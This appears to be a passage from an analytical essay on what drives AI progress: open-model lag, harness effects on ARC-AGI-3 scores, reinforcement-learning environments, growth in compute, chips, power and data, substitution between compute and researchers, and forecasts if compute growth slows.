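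The gap looks larger on some tests. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports a lag of about seven months on questions about photographs of IKEA furniture assembly. *How far behind are open models* finds that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two compared with private ones, whose questions developers can't see. It also warns that people sometimes test open models through outside hosting companies that run them badly, which would exaggerate the lag.

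Some people attribute the short lag to distillation from the leading models. Distillation would save the follower much of the trial and error of reinforcement learning, and it would explain how Kimi K2.5 came within 2 points of GPT-5 with perhaps a tenth of the training compute.

A lag of a few months fits explanations other than distillation equally well. Followers can read published research, hire experienced people, filter their data better and aim at benchmarks they know matter. Kimi K2.5 also came out almost six months after GPT-5, by which time everyone's methods had improved. To measure the role of distillation, someone would have to train the same model with and without a stronger model's outputs and count the compute used to produce those outputs. Comparing released models can't isolate that role, because companies seldom say what their training data contains.

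### The software around a model

A model's score also depends on its harness, the program that passes it information, stores its notes and carries out its actions. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of unfamiliar interactive puzzles, all of which people can solve. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, reported two scores for GPT-6 Astra on the same day in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026). The model scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness and 99.9% with one that used OpenAI's features for managing the model's context, the text available to it as it works.

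Pretraining, reinforcement learning and data were identical in the two tests, so none of them can explain the 37-point difference. Better context management probably explains it, but the model may also have used different amounts of inference compute because of the harnesses. The foundation considers the lower score the fair one for comparing companies, because it tests every model with the same harness. The higher score better indicates what a customer with OpenAI's software could achieve on such puzzles.

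Most studies of AI progress don't treat the harness as a separate input. If a developer improves its harness between two releases, a regression on training compute will attribute the gain to better algorithms. In Sutton's terms, a way to keep track of long interactions is a general method, whereas hints about how ARC puzzles work would be built-in knowledge.

### Who builds the practice tasks

Reasoning models seem to support the bitter lesson. They are trained with reinforcement learning, which is a form of learning from experience, and they try several lines of thought before answering, which resembles search. Engineers do not have to write down how to prove a theorem. This partly answers Sutton's complaint that language models depend on human knowledge.

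People still choose the tasks and build the environments where models practise. An environment for office work might include a copy of a spreadsheet program, a set of assignments and a checker for the results. Epoch says the supply of these environments could limit further training. It also attributes much of the likely improvement in reinforcement learning since o3 to better and more varied environments.

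Patel's objection to building in skills one by one applies even if models won't soon learn on the job. In that case, the list of skills to build in is endless, because almost every job includes small tasks specific to one company or even one person. A new employee learns these tasks without a specially built simulator.

The pattern of gains gives this some support. Reasoning has helped most in mathematics and programming, where developers have the most practice tasks and reliable checkers. Ho and Berg found almost no benefit on a creative writing benchmark or one that tests identifying where a photograph was taken, and the flat trend on WeirdML is consistent with this. But only about a tenth of the benchmarks they examined showed essentially no improvement, and far more should have if each environment taught just one skill. Because benchmarks mostly consist of questions with clear answers,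 this is weaker evidence about ordinary work.

Designing an environment also differs from writing the solution into the system. DeepMind's engineers gave AlphaZero the rules of Go and a way to tell who had won, but no strategy. Likewise, when a checker confirms whether a set of accounts balances, the model still has to find the method. Patel's objection applies more strongly to the choice of tasks, because a developer who picks a thousand spreadsheet exercises has decided which skill the model will learn.

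Another reply to Patel is that AI could build the environments. A model that writes software well could produce a simulated accounting system, thousands of assignments and programs to check them. Developers can already automate part of the work of selecting problems. A model learns nothing from a problem it always or never solves, because all its attempts get the same score. Khatri and colleagues had their software drop such problems from each batch and permanently retire any that the model solved at least 90% of the time, and both changes raised the performance ceiling.

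Writing good new tasks is harder. If a checker accepts wrong answers, reinforcement learning will teach the model to produce them, and a model that can't do a job well may not be able to write a reliable checker for it. METR's staff had models design AI evaluations, which is much like designing environments, and found none of them useful. The supply of good environments still depends heavily on people, but models may improve at designing them quickly. If they do, developers could use compute to generate practice material, as AlphaZero did by playing games against itself, and Patel's list of skills would matter much less.

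## How fast the inputs grow, and whether one can replace another

Almost all the evidence on AI progress comes from years in which compute, data and research staff grew together. To judge how long progress can last, we need to know how fast each input has grown, what might stop its growth, and whether more of one could make up for less of another.

| Input | Growth per year | Period |
|---|---|---|
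| Compute for the largest language model training runs | 5-fold | Since 2020 |
| Cost of those runs | 3.5-fold | Not given |
| Duration of those runs | 1.4-fold | Since 2020 |
| AI chip performance per dollar | 1.49-fold | Since 2023 |
| Computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter | 2.5-fold | Since 2024 |
| Size of training datasets | 2.5-fold | Recent years |
| Staff at leading AI companies | 2- to 3-fold | 2023 to 2025 |

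Most of these rates come from Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a dashboard updated in November 2026. The duration figure comes from a separate Epoch AI analysis, the dataset figure from Bengio and colleagues, and the staff figure from estimates collected by Cunningham and colleagues. Epoch AI gives a 90% interval of 4-fold to 6-fold for the compute rate. The dataset rate roughly matches the Chinchilla scaling rule, under which a developer with 5 times as much compute should use about 2.2 times as much text.

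Research spending is harder to track because companies don't publish it in full. OpenAI's projected spending on research compute rose 1.8-fold between 2024 and 2025. Companies have also begun to use their own models for research. In an OpenAI chart that Willison (2026) reproduces, the median researcher's use of coding agents rose from almost nothing in February 2026 to about $600 a day in late August.

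### Cheaper chips or bigger budgets

Sutton attributed the bitter lesson to the falling cost of computation. If compute for the largest runs grows 5-fold a year while their cost grows 3.5-fold, each dollar buys about 1.43 times as much compute as the year before (5 / 3.5). On a logarithmic scale, cheaper computation then accounts for log(1.43) / log(5), or 22%, of the growth in compute, and higher spending accounts for the other 78%.

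This calculation is valid only if both rates describe the same runs over the same years, and Epoch gives neither a period nor a definition for its cost figure. The best check is the price of chips, which Epoch measures separately. If compute per dollar grew 1.49-fold a year, it would account for 25% of the growth in compute, close to the first answer.

Cheaper computation plays a larger role in older figures. Epoch AI found that the hardware and energy cost of frontier training runs had grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016, and it put growth in compute at 4- to 5-fold a year from 2010 to May 2024. If those rates are comparable, cheaper computation accounted for roughly two fifths of the growth in compute.

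A chart by Poleg, based on Epoch's data up to July 2026, shows that the cost of the most expensive run has risen only about tenfold since GPT-4. That is 2-fold a year, much slower than 3.5-fold, and would account for only 43% of a 5-fold yearly growth in compute. But the data covers only some models, and companies have disclosed little about their recent runs. Chip prices seem more reliable, and they imply that higher spending has recently accounted for about three quarters of the growth in compute.

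Sutton's premise is still true, since the compute a dollar buys doubles about every 1.7 years. But if budgets stopped growing, a tenfold increase in compute would take almost six years instead of 17 months, and built-in knowledge would keep its advantage correspondingly longer.

### Limits on chips, power and money

Training runs use more compute partly because they last longer. Epoch AI estimates that longer training accounts for about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018. It argues that runs of more than about nine months are uneconomic, and expects the largest runs to reach that limit around 2027. After that, developers would have to use more or better chips to maintain that growth.

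The supply of chips may not grow fast enough to keep up with the largest training runs. If training compute grows 5-fold a year and run duration grows 1.4-fold, the computing power in use at any moment has to grow about 3.6-fold. The computing power of newly sold chips is growing only 2.5-fold a year, down from roughly 6-fold in 2023. The total stock of AI computing power has recently grown faster, about 3.3-fold a year, but its growth will slow towards 2.5-fold unless sales speed up again. The largest runs would therefore need a rising share of the world's AI chips, while developers also want more chips for experiments and for serving customers.

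Data centres are another constraint. The largest are approaching a gigawatt of power, enough for about a million American homes, and a site that size takes about two years to build. Colossus 2 in Memphis, the largest known AI data centre, has the computing power of 1.5 million H100 chips. Epoch expects Meta's Hyperion site to reach the equivalent of 3.7 million by January 2028, which implies that the computing power of the largest known site will slightly more than double each year. Developers can train across several sites, but building enough sites may be difficult. Cunningham and colleagues cite a report that local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

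Funding might keep up with training costs for some years. AI companies' revenue has grown about 3-fold a year, so a training run whose cost rises 3.5-fold a year takes only a slightly larger share of revenue each year. Outside investors also cover much of the spending. But revenue can't triple indefinitely. At 3.5-fold growth a year, the cost of a training run would rise from $1 billion to about $525 billion in five years. Epoch thinks the current trends in compute and power can continue through 2030, which is plausible only if revenue or investors' confidence keeps growing very quickly.

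### How much text is left, and how much models need

Epoch AI estimates that about 300 trillion tokens of high-quality text exist and that developers will use them up between 2026 and 2032, according to Longterm Wiki, a secondary source. A developer that now trains on 30 trillion tokens and expands its dataset 2.5-fold a year would reach the limit in two and a half years. Training on the same text four times, which is almost as useful as having new text, would delay this by only a year and a half.

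People need far less data than models do. In *The data black hole at the center of AI* (June 2026), Patel estimates that a person hears and reads about 200 million tokens by adulthood, while leading models train on tens to hundreds of trillions, at least 50,000 times as many. Sample efficiency, or how well a system learns from a given amount of data, may have improved little in recent years. Patel thinks developers have mostly made the training data broader and better instead.

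A common reply, similar to Amodei's, is that evolution did the equivalent of pretraining for us. Patel answers that the human genome is about 3 gigabytes, of which only 1–2% codes for proteins, whereas the parameters of a leading model take up terabytes. Evolution may have supplied good learning rules, but the genome is too small to store that much learned knowledge. This argument seems convincing for stored facts but less so for the brain's starting structure, because a short set of instructions can build something complicated.

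Others point out that children also see, hear and touch the world, which might add tens or hundreds of billions of tokens. Patel replies that people who are blind or deaf from birth miss much of that information and are just as intelligent.

A larger model would learn more from each token, but the Chinchilla formula limits how much this can help. When a developer divides compute well between model size and text, the limits on each add about equally to the loss. An infinitely large model would remove the part due to size, so the part due to text could double without raising the total. With the corrected constants, that part doubles when the text shrinks about 7-fold. Patel gives a factor of about 10. Both are far below 50,000, so scaling up the standard recipe can't close the gap. The gains from stronger weight decay and ensembling suggest that a different recipe might, although those gains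 were much too small.

After pretraining, models still need far more practice than people do. A student might try a textbook problem once or twice, while a model in reinforcement learning may attempt it hundreds or thousands of times. Patel writes that for each skill, companies pay at least hundreds of experts to produce examples and marking schemes. Inefficient learning can still be profitable, because a company trains a model once and then uses it in billions of sessions, but it is a much greater handicap in jobs that regularly involve unfamiliar problems.

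### Whether AI can make its own data

Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) presents a more optimistic view of data. The essay is about a software intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve AI software at an accelerating rate without more chips. It distinguishes the quantity of data from its quality and its coverage (the range of skills it teaches).

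Forethought expects the quantity of data to cause little trouble during such an explosion, because better software achieves the same capability with less compute and data. Researchers can also reuse one dataset in many experiments.

Data quality is a harder problem. Companies have improved their data by filtering out bad text and paying experts, which brings it closer to the best human work. To go beyond that, AI systems would have to produce better examples than any they had seen. Forethought believes they can do this by thinking for longer or by practising on tasks that a program can check. But this takes more work than collecting what experts already know.

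Coverage could also get worse as research advances. Today's models understand the transformer partly because people have written millions of explanations and programs that use it. If an AI system invented a replacement, none of that material would exist for the new design. A model that learns slowly from a few examples might then be worse at improving its own invention than at improving the transformer.

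Forethought concludes that these problems would slow the explosion but not stop it from accelerating. Suppose three successive improvements would have taken 12, 9 and 7 months. If the data problems make each take 50% longer, they take 18, 13.5 and 10.5 months, and each still takes less time than the one before.

The argument depends on each step being delayed by about the same proportion. If good data became harder to make with each generation, the later steps could take longer than the earlier ones. Forethought also expects AI researchers to invent a learning method as efficient as a person's, after which data for ordinary jobs would be easy to collect. A thousand people recording their work for four months would provide over 300 years of experience. The main uncertainty is whether models that learn inefficiently can find such a method, which Patel leaves for a later essay. Forethought accepts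 that data could significantly delay the automation of AI research in the first place.

### Replacing compute with researchers

If compute becomes scarce, developers might hire more researchers or use AI systems as researchers. How much this would help depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another.

A courier company needs one bicycle for each rider. Extra riders without bicycles deliver nothing, so the elasticity of substitution is zero. A farm can remove weeds with workers or machines. If wages rise 10% relative to the price of machines and the farm responds by using about 20% more machines per worker, the elasticity is about 2.

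Economists call inputs substitutes if the elasticity is above 1 and complements if it is below 1. The difference becomes enormous when one input grows much faster than the other. Suppose a company has 100 times as many equally good researchers but no more compute, and both inputs start with equal weight in a standard production function:

| Elasticity of substitution | Increase in effective research |
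|---|---|
| 2.58 | 35-fold |
| 1 | 10-fold |
| 0.5 | 2-fold |
| 0 | None |

With an elasticity of 0.5, even an infinite number of researchers could only double the amount of effective research.

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to estimate this elasticity using 27 observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024, each covering one company in one year. As compute became cheaper relative to wages, the companies used much more compute per employee. This implied an elasticity of 2.58, so researchers and compute looked like good substitutes.

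They then assumed that researchers need experiments close to the size of the largest models. Compute had become cheaper, but the largest models had grown so quickly that each such experiment became more expensive, even relative to wages. The companies still devoted a growing share of their spending to compute, as they would if they couldn't replace these experiments with staff. Under this assumption, the estimated elasticity was −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

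We can't determine from the data which version is right. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute in most years, so they assumed that every company always used a third as much compute for research as for training. Under this assumption, the number of near-frontier experiments a company could run never changed, which they admit could badly distort the second estimate. The ratio is also doubtful. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to experiments and 10% to final training runs. That would make the ratio nine to one instead of one to three, although the two figures may rest on different definitions of research and training.

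### How much compute past innovations needed

Barnett (2025) took a more direct approach in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*. He listed 36 pretraining improvements used in Llama 3 or DeepSeek-V3, then estimated the compute behind the experiments in each original paper. The transformer took about 4e19 FLOP on a single machine with eight chips. That is five times OpenAI's 2018 estimate but still very little. Nine of the 36 needed almost no compute because they were faster ways to do the same calculation, although testing some of them required many chips.

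Researchers limited to the compute used to train GPT-2, or to eight H100 chips, could have made about half of the innovations. Barnett concludes that limits on compute alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

The compute needed to develop an innovation is rising, though. It grew 2.53-fold a year (95% confidence interval 1.86 to 3.38), excluding innovations that needed almost none. If that continued until 2028, a typical innovation would take about 1e24 FLOP. But the compute used in the largest training runs grew faster, at 5-fold a year, which is some evidence against the idea that useful experiments must stay close to frontier scale.

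Barnett's figures leave out failed experiments, later tests at large scale and anything companies kept secret. They also count every innovation equally, however much compute it saved. An idea that takes little compute to discover may still need a lot of compute to be useful, as the transformer's growing advantage over the LSTM suggests. If compute were limited, researchers could therefore still have plenty of new ideas but benefit much less from some of them.

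### Could AI researchers keep progress going?

Cunningham and colleagues calculate how useful AI would have to be in research for progress to keep accelerating without more chips or people. They define research effort as a combination of staff, experiments and AI systems' work. They assume that research effort and software efficiency have both tripled each year, so a given percentage increase in effort eventually produces an equal percentage increase in efficiency.

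One more point on the ECI takes roughly 15% more effective compute. Acceleration can therefore sustain itself only if each extra point raises research effort by at least 15%. If it raises effort by less, progress slows unless people add other inputs.

To estimate the actual figure, Cunningham and colleagues used a survey in which Anthropic's engineers said that Claude made them about four times as productive. Capability had risen by 16 ECI points since early 2025, when the benefit was close to zero. A fourfold gain over 16 points is 9% per point, which is below the threshold. The researchers think the engineers probably overestimated the gain. The gain also applies only to people's work, which is one part of research effort.

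The threshold is at least as uncertain as the estimate. If software improved 10-fold a year, as Ho guesses, instead of 3-fold, the threshold would fall to about 7% by the same calculation, and 9% would be enough. Faster growth in research effort would raise the threshold again, and OpenAI has reported that the share of its research compute used for internal coding agents grew 100-fold in six months. In a note published by METR (2026), Cunningham and Whitfill call the calculation very loose and don't rule out a long, rapid acceleration. The benefit per point also seems to be rising, and METR's later investigation of Anthropic is consistent with this.

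### What to expect if compute slows

Suppose spending on training runs stops growing, so that compute grows only as fast as chips improve, 1.49-fold a year. If software had been improving 3-fold a year, effective compute had been growing 15-fold. What happens next depends mostly on software:

| What software does | Software progress per year | Growth in effective compute per year | Pace compared with before |
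|---|---|---|---|
| Continues at the same rate | 3-fold | 4.5-fold | 55% |
| Slows in proportion to compute | 1.3-fold | 2-fold | 25% |
| Speeds up enough to compensate | 10-fold | 15-fold | 100% |

People who simply add up the inputs' past contributions implicitly expect the first outcome. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* assumes the second. In its model, software improves only through compute for experiments, so halving compute growth also halves the growth of METR's time horizon. OpenAI's spending projections imply that compute growth slows from about 2028, in which case the model predicts a one-month time horizon in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% reliability, the delay is seven years. These dates may be too late, because the forecast starts from a doubling time of seven months and the recent one is about four. The model also assumes there will be no software intelligence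 explosion.

Forethought's view is closest to the third outcome, but the essay concedes that improvements that depend on scale could very plausibly prevent it. Without a large contribution from AI researchers, the result seems most likely to fall between the first two outcomes. Barnett's evidence suggests that people would keep finding new methods, but the ablations suggest that some of those methods would be worth less without more compute.

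Ilya Sutskever, who left OpenAI in 2024 and founded Safe Superintelligence, expects new ideas to matter more than any of these calculations suggest. In a November 2025 interview with Patel, he described 2012 to 2020 as an age of research and 2020 to 2025 as an age of scaling, and said another age of research was now beginning. He thought 100 times more compute would make a difference but wouldn't transform what AI can do. In his view, models generalise much worse than people, and scaling current methods further would leave something important missing.

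Sutskever's position is compatible with the bitter lesson, because what's missing could be a better general learning method. It also fits the gap in sample efficiency, which the standard recipe can't close with larger models. But he hasn't said what he thinks the solution is, and his company depends on the claim that research matters more than having the most chips. Capability has kept rising quickly since the interview, but the gains came from new methods as well as more compute, so they don't refute him.

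If compute keeps growing 5-fold a year, the largest training runs in about autumn 2028 will use 100 times as much as those in late 2025. With flat budgets, reaching that level would take until about 2037. Even then, the result would fairly test his prediction only if somebody trained a model using methods close to those of 2025.
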